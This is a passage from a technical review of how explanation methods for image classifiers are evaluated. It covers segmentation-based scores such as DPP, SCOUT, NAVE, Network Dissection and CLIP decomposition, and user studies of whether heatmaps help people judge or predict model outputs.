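Counting negative attribution outside the mask as correct is reasonable for some medical images. In a chest X-ray, for example, clear lung tissue outside the mask may be evidence against infection. But evidence against a class can also lie on the object. A classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs might treat a cat's floppy ear as evidence against "cat", although the ear is inside the cat's mask.

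DPP can score an accurate map below an inaccurate one. Suppose a bird's head adds 0.6 to the score for its species, and an unusually coloured wing subtracts 0.2. The reeds add 0.2, and a boat in the background subtracts 0.1. A map with exactly these values has three quarters of its positive attribution on the bird and one third of its negative attribution off it, so its DPP is 0.54. A map that marks the whole bird positive and everything else negative scores 1, although it gives the wing and the reeds the wrong sign.

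The accurate map scores only slightly higher than random noise. If the mask covers a share $m$ of the image, a random signed map has about $m$ of its positive attribution inside the mask and $1-m$ of its negative attribution outside it. These two shares average to 0.5 for any mask.

A map that locates the object but mixes positive and negative values there can also score 0.5. If the same share $s$ of the positive and of the negative attribution lies inside the mask, the score is $(s+1-s)/2=0.5$. A map with all its attribution on the object, half of it positive and half negative, therefore gets the same score as noise.

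This may explain an odd pattern in Cedro and Chlebus's results. For the three gradient methods that produce signed maps, every average DPP was between 0.495 and 0.504, even though some of these maps located the object slightly better than chance. On the pet photographs, for example, Integrated Gradients for the pretrained ResNet-50 had a DPP of 0.500 but a rank accuracy of 0.358, against a chance level of about 0.30. Cedro and Chlebus acknowledge that DPP hardly distinguishes between these methods.

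DPP doesn't measure completeness in any of the three senses. One positive pixel on the object and one negative pixel outside it are enough for a perfect score. A researcher can check whether a negative area counts against the class by hiding it and seeing whether the class score rises, though the effect may depend on the rest of the image.

### Parts that distinguish two classes

Finer annotations could fix the scores in the bird's head example. If the mask covered only the head, the map of the head would have an IoU of 1 and the map of the whole bird an IoU of 0.20. But it is hard to know which part the mask should cover.

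*SCOUT* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2020) highlights the region that explains why a photograph belongs to class A and not to class B. To find this region, it multiplies three maps: one is large where the evidence for A is strong, one where the evidence for B is weak, and one where the classifier is confident. Repeating this on a photograph of B with the classes reversed gives a second region, and the two together form the explanation. For the Laysan and Sooty albatrosses, the regions should show the Laysan's white throat and yellow bill and the Sooty's black throat and bill.

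Wang and Vasconcelos built the answer key from CUB-200, whose annotators marked 15 body parts on each bird as points and described their colours and shapes. For each pair of species, they measured how much the descriptions of each part differed. They counted the 80% of combinations of part and species pair with the largest differences as correct answers. Precision is the share of highlighted parts that are correct answers, and recall is the share of correct answers that are highlighted. For scenes, they used object masks from the ADE20K dataset and counted an object as a correct answer if it appeared in scenes of class A but never in scenes of class B.

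With a VGG16 network and a randomly chosen second species, SCOUT's precision was 0.84, compared with 0.76 for an earlier method by Goyal and colleagues. But a randomly chosen part would be right about 80% of the time, because the answer key contains 80% of the combinations. When a weaker network chose the second species, which tended to make the two species more alike, precision fell to 0.64 for SCOUT and 0.56 for the earlier method. A random choice would probably be right less often there too, since similar species differ in fewer parts.

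Recall is closer to a measure of completeness than IoU with a bird's outline, because it measures how many of the distinguishing parts an explanation includes. In this comparison, recall was at most 0.05 for either method on VGG16. The highlighted regions covered only about 0.5% of the image, a size that the slower method could handle, so they were unlikely to include several parts.

In a teaching experiment, people who used SCOUT's highlights to learn the difference between two similar warblers classified 95% of new photographs correctly, compared with 60% for people shown random regions and 77% for people shown the whole images. This is good evidence that the highlighted regions help people distinguish the birds, but the regions could do so even if the classifier used something else.

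Scoring a map against part annotations assumes that the classifier separates two classes by the parts whose descriptions differ most. For similar species, this is more plausible than assuming that it relies on the whole object, but it can still be wrong. A network might recognise the Laysan albatross by its bill alone, and a correct and complete map would then lose recall for omitting the throat. The network might also use the background, which Wang and Vasconcelos treat as irrelevant when the earlier method highlights it.

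Researchers can test the new assumption by changing one part at a time, as FunnyBirds does with drawn birds. In photographs of the Laysan albatross, they could darken the bill, the throat, and then both, and record how far the network's score for "Laysan" falls relative to its score for "Sooty". Darkening both matters because, as with the two wheels, either part may be enough on its own to identify the bird.

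## Segmentation as a test of concepts and internal representations

Part annotations, like object masks, still test a map as an explanation of one label. Other explanations describe what a network's internal layers represent, regardless of the label it outputs. Comparing regions in a layer with outlines of birds directly tests the claim that the layer separates birds from their surroundings, because that claim is about where the birds are.

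Such a comparison still leaves open what the network does with the layer. Suppose a layer holds two numbers for each patch $p$ of a photograph. The first, $a_p$, is high on beaks, and the second, $b_p$, is high anywhere on a bird. The rest of the network computes the score for "bird" as

$$f=\sum_p a_p .$$

Reading off $b_p$ gives a perfect outline of the bird, yet setting every $b_p$ to zero would not change any label. The layer therefore contains the outline, but the network doesn't use it. A segmentation score can show that information is present and spatially organised. To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to change the layer and run the rest of the network to see whether the output changes.

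### NAVE: regions from clustered activations

Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation*, a paper they have since revised, propose a method called NAVE. It divides a photograph into regions that an encoder, the part of a network before the final classification step, represents in similar ways:

1. Run the photograph through the encoder, with its weights fixed, and save the outputs of a few chosen blocks of layers.
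2. Enlarge the coarser outputs to the grid of the earliest chosen block.
3. At each grid position, divide each block's vector of values by its length, then scale it down according to how many values it has, so that a block with many values does not dominate.
4. Join the vectors from all the blocks into one long vector per position.
5. Sort the positions into $K$ groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of $K$ centres and moves the centres until the groups settle.

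Early blocks contribute edges and texture, and late blocks more abstract content. For transformers, Boubekki and colleagues use only the last block.

NAVE uses no labels or gradients, so retraining the final classifier does not change its map. If two classifiers shared an encoder, but one relied on beaks and the other on reeds, NAVE would produce the same map for both. It therefore cannot explain a decision, and Boubekki and colleagues present it as a description of the encoder.

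They test whether NAVE's regions match objects on two Pascal VOC datasets and on COCO20k, a subset of COCO. NAVE produces five groups per photograph, and a photograph counts as a success if a box drawn from one of the regions has an IoU above 0.5 with an annotated box. The table gives success rates in percent for ViT-S/16, a small transformer trained with DINO, which needs no labels. CONE-SHAP is another concept method, and the remaining four methods are dedicated object finders.

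| Method | VOC07 | VOC12 | COCO20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-seg | 45.8 | 46.2 | 42.1 |
| CONE-SHAP | 51.6 | 49.6 | 52.4 |
| LOST | 61.9 | 64.0 | 50.7 |
| NAVE | 63.1 | 64.3 | 61.0 |
| TokenCut | 68.8 | 72.1 | 58.8 |
| WSCUOD | 70.6 | 72.1 | 63.5 |

WSCUOD beats NAVE on all three datasets, and TokenCut beats NAVE on two. Boubekki and colleagues also acknowledge that their scores for NAVE are overestimates, because they choose the region whose box best fits the true box, which an object finder would not have.

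On the other hand, NAVE's scores use a cautious rule for drawing boxes, which centres a smaller box on the middle of the region. With ordinary boxes around the whole region, the scores rise to 74.3, 76.1 and 68.4, above every method in the table. The ranking therefore depends on the box rule, and neither version is a fair comparison, because NAVE uses the correct answer to pick its region. This matters less for the claim about the encoder, which requires only that some region matches the object.

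### How much an untrained network achieves

A region can match an object only because the object differs in colour from its background. To see how much of the score comes from what the encoder learned, Boubekki and colleagues applied NAVE to a network with random weights, as in randomisation checks on attribution maps. They also scored SLIC, an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour without using a neural network.

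| Source of the regions | VOC07 | VOC12 | COCO20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 trained on ImageNet | 68.7 | 69.5 | 64.1 |
| ViT-S/16 trained on chest X-rays | 42.8 | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| ViT-S/16 with random weights | 45.2 | 46.9 | 48.0 |
| ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet | 44.1 | 45.3 | 48.6 |
| Raw pixels, grouped by SLIC | 43.1 | 46.0 | 38.5 |

On VOC07, a network with random weights scores 45.2, about two thirds of the trained network's 68.7. The 23.5-point gap is evidence that training on ImageNet organised the representation around objects, but its size depends on the number of groups. With three groups instead of five, the trained network scores 62.0 and the random one 52.6, a gap of 9.4 points.

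SLIC is an imperfect control because it favours compact regions, while NAVE's groups can take any shape. Running k-means on raw pixel colours and positions, with the same $K$, would show more precisely what the encoder adds to the clustering.

In the table, ViT-B/16 does no better than a network with random weights, even though it is a larger network and learned from the same photographs as the best one. It may still have learned about objects. Boubekki and colleagues suspect that it splits them into smaller pieces, which clustering into five groups cannot recombine. A low score may therefore mean either that the network lacks the information or that the clustering failed to extract it.

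Boubekki and colleagues' unsupervised segmentation test shows how much a generous scoring rule can raise scores. On a subset of COCO20k, PiCIE, an existing method, had a mean IoU of 14.9%. When they gave each of its segments the best-fitting label in each image, the same segments scored 31.5%. NAVE's best variant scored 82.6% under this rule, partly because it produces smaller segments, which are easier to match. Random segments of the same sizes would be a useful control.

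### Classification from the regions

In a separate experiment, Boubekki and colleagues tested whether NAVE's groups contain enough information to identify the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each of three datasets and recorded what share of each photograph belonged to each group. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then predicted the label from these shares alone. On the CUB bird photographs, its accuracy was 66.0%, compared with 56.8% for the ResNet-50's own classifier. On STL10, a set of small photographs, the figures were 89.5% and 87.6%.

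This doesn't show that the ResNet-50 uses these groups to make its decisions. If anything, the nine-point gain on birds suggests that the encoder held information its own classifier didn't use. The groups also depend partly on the labels, because Boubekki and colleagues clustered each class separately and then merged the results.

A concept method can do well at classification but poorly at localisation. CRAFT, another concept method, matched or slightly beat the ResNet-50 in the classification test, scoring 57.2% on the birds. It scored only 30.5% in localisation on VOC07 with a DINO-trained ResNet-50, compared with 63.5% for NAVE and 43.1% for SLIC. CRAFT's concepts evidently carry information about the label without dividing the photograph into objects.

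NAVE can also display a planted cue. Boubekki and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays, and for some of them added a small black box to every training image without pneumonia. In those networks, a black box in a test image produced a group that spread far beyond the box. They call this direct evidence that the shortcut saturates the encoder. But they show only two test images, and for one of them the box also changed the map of networks trained without such boxes. A changed map can therefore mean only that the encoder registers the box. Checking whether the diagnosis changes when the box is removed would show whether the network relies on it.

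### One unit, one concept: Network Dissection

An older method supports a narrower claim, about a single unit (one convolutional filter and its feature map). In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) treat each unit as a segmentation program. They collected images with annotations for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. Each unit's mask covers the 0.5% of positions, across all images, where its activation is highest. They label the unit with the concept whose annotations have the highest IoU with the mask across the dataset, and call it a detector if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

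*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a critique of such methods, calls this threshold surprisingly low and notes that only a small fraction of units pass it, even in the most interpretable network. The objection is fair, but 0.04 is stricter than it sounds. A mask that covers 0.5% of positions cannot have an IoU above 0.05 with a concept that covers 10% of them, even if every marked position is right. A randomly placed mask of that size has an expected IoU of at most 0.005. However, each unit is compared with 1,197 concepts and keeps its best score, so the fairest comparison would be with the best score of a unit from an untrained network. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not how the networks rank.

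In the last convolutional layer of one network, raters found 71% of the automatic labels descriptive, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only units that raters could interpret.

The most instructive experiment in the paper changes the units without changing the network's behaviour. Bau and colleagues took a layer's output $f(x)$, a vector of 256 values at each position, and multiplied it by a random rotation $Q$. Each new unit was then a mixture of all the old ones. If the next stage of the network, $g$, first undoes the rotation, nothing is lost:

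$$g\big(Q^{\top}Qf(x)\big)=g\big(f(x)\big).$$

After the rotation, every image still gets the same label, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Bau and colleagues conclude that alignment between units and concepts is a real property of trained networks, which not every choice of axes would reveal. The experiment also means that a low Network Dissection score is not evidence that a layer lacks information, because the rotated layer contains the same information as the original.

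### Units that respond to several concepts

A unit can pass the threshold for more than one concept. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), Network Dissection collects all the passing concepts and names the unit after the one with the highest IoU. A single name leaves out some of what such a unit responds to. Bau and colleagues' examples include one unit that responds to horses and dogs and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets.

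One remedy is a longer label, such as "horse or dog". *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) describes a search that starts with single concepts, joins the best ones into logical combinations, and keeps the label with the highest IoU. Because the search still considers the shorter labels, allowing longer ones can raise the best score but cannot lower it. A rise in IoU is therefore weak evidence that the longer label describes the unit better, unless the improvement also holds on new images.

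Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, asked how many units are needed to segment one concept. They learned a weight for every unit in a layer so that the weighted combination segmented the concept, and tested the result on held-out images. Combinations scored higher on average than the best single unit, and up to four times as high for some colours. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, segmentation was best with 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The same unit often helped to segment several concepts.

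So a concept usually involves many units, and a unit usually responds to several concepts. But Fong and Vedaldi used masks to learn the weights that combine the units, and the network may not combine them in the same way. A learned combination that performs well is again evidence that information about the concept is present in the network.

### Removing units

Switching units off provides the missing evidence that the network uses them. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured how much accuracy fell when a single unit was removed, both overall and for the most affected class. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) combined unit removal with Network Dissection in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

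Bau and colleagues found that the four most important units for "ski resort", out of 512 in the last convolutional layer, had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. Setting those four to zero lowered the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy across all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they kept only those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. The pattern was similar across all the classes. They ranked the units on training images and measured the loss of accuracy on other images, so the result can't be explained by choosing units that happened to matter for the test images.

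The network clearly uses these units, but not necessarily because they respond to snow. Removing a "snow" unit that also responds to fog or white walls would do the same damage. The overlap behind a label can also be slight. One unit in the same network had an IoU of only 9.0% with aeroplanes, yet it told ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the other classes with 85.6% accuracy, so a label can be fairly good despite a low IoU. Editing the snow out of photographs and checking that the unit's activity and the score for "ski resort" fall together would test the label as well as the unit.

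In a network that generates pictures, the effect of removing units is visible. Bau and colleagues switched off 20 units labelled "tree" in a generator of outdoor church scenes, and more than half of the tree pixels disappeared. The buildings stayed, and the generator filled in walls that the trees had hidden. The label predicts the effect of switching off the units, which an overlap score alone cannot establish.

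### Segmenting with CLIP's own sums

For one kind of network, part of the link to the output follows from the architecture. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, use the fact that CLIP's transformer builds its summary of an image by addition. Each layer adds something to the summary, and each attention layer's addition is itself a sum over image patches. If $c_i$ is everything the attention layers add from patch $i$, the image representation is approximately

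$$M(I)\approx\sum_i c_i .$$

CLIP compares $M(I)$ with the text's vector $T$, so the product $c_i\cdot T$ is patch $i$'s direct contribution to the match. These products form the heatmap.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested how much the terms left out of the approximation matter. In one CLIP model, replacing the direct contributions of all non-attention layers with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Nearly all of the remaining direct effect came from the last four attention layers.

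On ImageNet-Segmentation, Gandelsman and colleagues report a mean IoU of 54.5% for the heatmaps, 47.5% for Chefer and colleagues' method and 43.8% for raw attention weights. The score supports their claim that the patches that push the representation towards "dog" tend to show the dog. The evidence of use comes from the sum and the replacement test, which do not depend on the masks.

By the last four layers, however, attention has already moved information between patches, so the vector at a patch of reeds may carry information about the bird beside it. Gandelsman and colleagues analysed only direct effects, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Their map shows where the final layers collected information, which may not be where that information entered the model.

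They also labelled attention heads, the parallel units inside each attention layer, with text, and tested the effect of switching some off on Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes land and water birds onto matching or mismatched backgrounds. In one model, switching off the heads with labels about places raised accuracy on the group where it was lowest from 47.7% to 72.9%. Switching off ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five attempts, so the labels account for about 15 of the 25 points. In the largest model, accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 43.3% when the place heads were switched off. This is evidence that the labels of those heads are informative, but it doesn't test the segmentation maps.

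*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) applied a similar decomposition to four other transformers and reported pixel accuracies from 0.71 to 0.77 in zero-shot segmentation, which involves no training on masks.

### Reading an image generator

*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) studies Flux, a transformer that generates images from text. The user supplies a few words, such as "dragon" and "sky", and the method turns each into a vector that passes through the network alongside the image. At every layer, the concept vectors gather information from the image patches and from one another, using the weights that Flux applies to its text prompt. The patches receive no information from the concept vectors, so the image stays the same. The method then compares each patch's output vector with each concept's and averages the results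 over the last ten layers that keep text and image separate.

To compare the maps with masks, Helbling and colleagues fed real photographs to Flux with some noise added. They supplied the name of the object in each photograph, along with background words such as "grass". On ImageNet-Segmentation, the mean IoU depended heavily on which vectors they compared:

| What the method compares | Mean IoU |
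|---|---|
| Value vectors | 29.7% |
| Cross-attention | 59.9% |
| Attention outputs | 71.0% |

All three figures come from the same network and photographs. If Helbling and colleagues had looked only at value vectors, Flux would have seemed to encode little about where objects are. A high score therefore depends on both the network and the method used to read it. That method includes a softmax, which normalises each patch's scores across the concepts, and without it the best figure drops to 65.0%.

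Comparisons between methods are less reliable because the networks differ. Helbling and colleagues report 61.95% for Chefer and colleagues' method and list the network as CLIP. But Chefer and colleagues published that exact figure in 2020, before CLIP came out, and Gandelsman and colleagues measured 47.5% for the same method on CLIP. The network may therefore account for about 14 points that seem to come from the method. ConceptAttention's lead over Flux's own cross-attention is more reliable, and it was even larger on Pascal VOC photographs with several classes, at 51.4% to 27.0%.

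The result supports the claim that Flux's internal vectors distinguish a dog from the grass around it, position by position. It can't show that Flux uses this distinction to draw dogs, because the design prevents the concept vectors from affecting the image. Helbling and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing cross-attention maps made images match their prompts better. This is evidence that image generators use cross-attention maps, which had the lower segmentation score, but it comes from generators other than Flux. An equivalent test for ConceptAttention would alter the attention outputs at the dog's patches and check whether the dog changes while the grass stays the same.

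### Features from sparse autoencoders

Because single units mix concepts, researchers now often use sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers. For most of the models, the autoencoder had 7,680 features, with 38 active at a time. The paper criticises Network Dissection for using a fixed list of concepts and for treating agreement with those concepts as interpretability.

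Colin and colleagues' test uses no object masks. Participants see images that strongly activate a feature, with heatmaps showing where it is active, and then click where they think it will respond in a new image. The score compares the click with the feature's RISE heatmap for that image, on a scale where 50 is chance. Because the heatmap only approximates where the feature responds, Colin and colleagues repeated the scoring with another attribution method and found broadly the same ranking of models.

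A ViT-B/16 trained on labels scored highest, at 86, and DINOv2, a newer network trained without labels, scored lowest, at 71. These two kinds of network ranked in the opposite order in Boubekki and colleagues' localisation test, where NAVE scored 44.1% on VOC07 with a label-trained ViT-B/16 and 63.8% with a DINOv2 network of similar size.

The two studies differ in too many ways for this to count as a contradiction, but there is a plausible explanation. Colin and colleagues found that models whose features respond in small, concentrated areas tend to be easier to predict, and Boubekki and colleagues suspect that ViT-B/16 divides objects into pieces. If a feature responds only to car wheels, a person could easily locate it in a new photograph, but a box around the wheels would match the car poorly.

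## Usefulness to people

A person who can predict where one of a network's features will respond has learned something about the network, but may be no better at any task they care about. Whether an explanation is useful depends on the task. Someone working with the wading-bird classifier might want to decide whether "bird" is the right label, predict how the classifier will label the next photograph, find out whether it relies on the reeds, or find the bird in the picture.

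| Task | What a helpful map does | Relation to overlap with the object |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | looks different when the label is wrong | helps only if overlap is lower for wrong labels |
| Predicting answers | shows a pattern that carries over to new images | depends on whether the model relies on the object |
| Finding a bias | highlights the unexpected evidence | often negative, if that evidence lies outside the object |
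| Locating an object | marks the object | direct |

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) wrote that it was still unclear how evaluating explanations relates to binary object localisation and semantic segmentation. User studies have clarified this relationship more for some of the four tasks than for others.

### Deciding whether a label is right

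Suppose a classifier labels 70% of photographs correctly. Method A's maps hit the object in 90% of photographs, whether or not the label is correct. The label is 70% likely to be correct after either a hit or a miss, so a user who relies on the maps can do no better than accept every label. Method B's maps hit the object in 80% of the correctly labelled photographs and 20% of the others. A user who accepts the label after a hit and rejects it after a miss will be right 80% of the time. But a benchmark that uses only correctly classified photographs would rank A first, with 90% against B's 80%.

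Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, tested how well people do this task. Their 320 lay participants and 11 machine-learning experts saw a photograph, the label a ResNet-34 had chosen and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Most lay participants also saw one kind of explanation:

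- a Grad-CAM map;
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the predicted class;
- a map from PoolNet, a program that finds the most eye-catching object in a picture and never uses the classifier;
- the three training photographs of the predicted class that the network represented most similarly.

Of the lay participants, 161 judged photographs from ImageNet and the other 159 judged photographs from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. For each dataset, Nguyen and colleagues chose 150 photographs that the network had labelled correctly, 150 that it had labelled incorrectly, and 150 adversarial ones, which they had altered slightly to make the network fail. The table gives the lay participants' average accuracy in percent.

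| What people saw besides the label | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Confidence and PoolNet | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Confidence and three similar photographs | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM users did about as well as people with no map and people whose maps contained no information about the classifier. None of the differences between the three kinds of heatmap was significant there. But with just over 30 people per group and a spread of about 8 points within each, the study could easily have missed a true difference of 3 points.

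Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so somebody who rejected every label would have scored about 67%. Every group averaged less than that on the dogs. On ImageNet, the five experts who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, and the six who saw similar photographs averaged 76.7%.

The high share of wrong labels matters because the groups differed in how readily they accepted a label. PoolNet users rejected labels more often than the other groups, which raised their accuracy when the network was wrong. Two kinds of map can therefore lead to the same average accuracy but affect people's decisions differently.

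Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for a more realistic mix of images, with no adversarial photographs and with easy and hard cases in their natural proportions. On ImageNet, an automatic rule that accepted labels above a certain confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8%, and people with heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. The heatmaps included PoolNet's, which suggests that some of the benefit came from drawing attention to the main object rather than from explaining the network. On the dog images, people with heatmaps did worse than the automatic rule.

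These results are probably modest partly because real maps are often like method A's. Nguyen and colleagues found that heatmaps often highlighted only the main object, whether or not the label was right. On the adversarial dog images, explanations tended to make people agree with the network's mistakes. A heatmap over a dog's body fits many breeds equally well, so it gives a lay person little reason to doubt the breed named in the label.

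### What the correlations with overlap can tell

In the same study, Nguyen and colleagues scored the Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation maps against annotated boxes for the 150 correctly labelled photographs in each dataset. They then correlated these scores with how accurately people had judged each photograph. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for box accuracy. In all other cases it was between −0.12 and 0.07.

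These weak correlations do not settle whether overlap predicts usefulness. Every label in this comparison was right, so "accuracy" means only how often people accepted a right label. Testing whether overlap helps people catch errors would require the photographs with wrong labels, for which Nguyen and colleagues did not compute overlap.

Nguyen and colleagues also calculated each correlation across photographs within one method. Somebody choosing a method wants to know whether the one with higher overlap helps people more, and two attribution methods are too few to answer that. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) state in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that results on annotation benchmarks do not correlate with how well attribution methods help people make decisions. That may be true, but Nguyen and colleagues' correlations are not evidence for it.

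Noise also pulls the correlations towards zero, because only about two people judged each photograph with each kind of map. For example, if the true acceptance rate averaged 80%, with a standard deviation of 20 points between photographs, a true correlation of 0.35 would appear as about 0.22. Even a correlation of 0.35 would leave seven eighths of the variation unexplained, so overlap would still be a poor guide to how people judge a particular photograph.

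A proper test would take perhaps a dozen explanation methods, measure overlap separately on photographs with right and wrong labels, and check whether the difference between the two scores predicts how many errors people catch.

### Predicting the model's answers and finding its biases

Colin and colleagues tested a different ability in their 2021 study, which had 1,150 participants. People first saw example images with the model's answer and an attribution map. They then saw new images without maps and had to predict what the model would answer. The score compares their accuracy with that of people who had trained on the same images without maps:

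$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x)=f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x)=f(x)\big)}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has studied $K$ examples with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has studied the same $K$ examples without maps. The formula does not use the true label. A value of 1 means the maps made no difference. The table combines three training sessions for each method.

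| Map shown in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Sliding-window occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The husky and wolf classifier was known to be biased towards using the background, such as snow or grass. After the third session, people who had trained with Grad-CAM correctly predicted 84.1% of its answers, compared with 62.9% for people who had trained without maps. A map that revealed this bias would score badly against an outline of the animal, as would a map that highlighted the source tags on the horse photographs.

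The control map in the husky experiment came from an older saliency model that marks whatever stands out in the picture, and it didn't help people. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, maps that PoolNet made without the classifier did about as well as Grad-CAM. PoolNet outlines objects and the older model does not, but the tasks probably explain much of the difference in results. Nguyen and colleagues asked people to judge labels, which they can often do from the photograph alone. The husky task required people to learn a classifier's quirks, which is impossible from a map that doesn't depend on the classifier.

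No method helped on ImageNet, where the classifier had got half the images wrong. Grad-CAM, the most useful method for the huskies, was the least useful there. Colin and colleagues found that tests of faithfulness did not predict when maps would help people either. They could predict this better from how complex a map was and how hard it was to tell *what* in the highlighted area mattered. Overlap scores measure only *where* the highlighted area is. If a network confuses two similar animals, a perfect outline of the animal does not show people whether the fur, ears or pose was responsible.

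Huskies and wolves in snow are also an intuitive case, so people had some prior reason to look at the background. Success with huskies doesn't show that the same maps would expose a subtler bias. When Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested explanations on unknown cues, the explanations did not help.

HIVE, an evaluation framework that Kim and colleagues published in 2022, is closer to the task of catching errors. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, participants see an image with several of a model's explanations and have to identify the model's output or pick the correct prediction. HIVE hides class names, which avoids a problem in Nguyen and colleagues' design, where participants who already knew what a bird looked like could ignore the map.

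Colin and colleagues object to experiments that leave the explanation visible while people predict the model's answer, because a map that gave the answer away would get a perfect score without teaching anyone how the model works. The objection is sound for prediction but weaker for catching errors, because a map that reveals a mistake, like the punctuation marks in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, is what the user wants.

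### How confident people feel and how they rate the maps

The 2026 sparse-autoencoder study by Colin and colleagues offers a less direct comparison. Participants clicked where they expected a feature to respond, described features in words and rated their own confidence. Across the six networks, neither the accuracy of the clicks nor the quality of the descriptions correlated significantly with how well the network's features supported semantic segmentation. The correlations were negative, from −0.54 to −0.77.

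With six networks, however, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to be significant, so the study could have missed a fairly strong relationship in either direction. Its segmentation score also rates the network rather than an explanation. The study included another measure that is closer to an overlap score, the agreement between the regions that drive a model and the regions people attend to. The correlations between this measure and the two tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.30, also far from significant.

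Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, with an average rating of 3.68 out of 5, although their clicks were least accurate for that network. People can evidently feel that they understand a feature when they don't, which is a problem for studies that rely only on participants' judgements of whether an explanation is good.

Mohseni and colleagues compared people's ratings of explanations with how well the explanations matched two kinds of annotation. One was an ordinary object mask. The other was a graded mask that combined the areas ten people marked as most representative of the object, and it was often strongest on an animal's face. Two hundred other participants rated Grad-CAM maps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs on a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings correlated at 0.43 with the maps' agreement with the graded masks and at 0.27 with their agreement with the object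 masks.

As expected, a mask that records what people find important predicts their ratings better than a plain outline does. The size of the gap is a little uncertain because the published p-values are inconsistent. The larger correlation has the larger p-value, although both come from the same photographs. Mohseni and colleagues also trimmed the graded masks to the object's edge to correct for shaky drawing, which removed anything participants had marked outside it, such as the dog's lead or basket.

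The study calls the two kinds of disagreement with a mask errors of "correctness" and "completeness", but it assumes that the maps are faithful to the model, so it measures their plausibility. No participant gave a map fewer than 3 points, even when it matched both masks poorly. Participants penalised maps more for missing part of the animal than for spilling into the background.

In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 90 people chose which of nine versions of a map fitted the object. The number of versions they accepted rose with IoU, nearly twice as steeply for heatmaps and contour lines as for plain masks. IoU is therefore a reasonable but rough guide to whether a map looks well aligned. But a map that looks well aligned can still mislead people about the model. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a map that covers a beagle well enough for a person to conclude that the model predicted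 "beagle" when it had predicted "grass".

The term "proxy task" has two meanings here. Overlap scores are proxy tasks that need no participants, but Buçinca and colleagues, in a 2020 study of how to evaluate explanations, use the term for a simplified task that people do, such as predicting a system's answer. Most of the experiments above are proxy tasks in that second sense. Mohseni and colleagues cite the study for the finding that trust and acceptance may not match how well people perform with a system, because people behave differently when they have a decision to make.

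### Should plausibility come first?

Some researchers nevertheless give priority to people's expectations. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, propose a way to filter the attention maps of vision transformers. In a supplement, they argue that measures of plausibility should take precedence over other criteria because people are the ones who will read the maps, but in the main text they call plausibility and faithfulness equally important.

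An explanation map that people cannot read cannot help them, however accurate it is. Nguyen and colleagues dropped Integrated Gradients and two other methods after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful. Mohseni and colleagues cite experiments in which people trusted and relied on a system less when its explanations made no sense to them.

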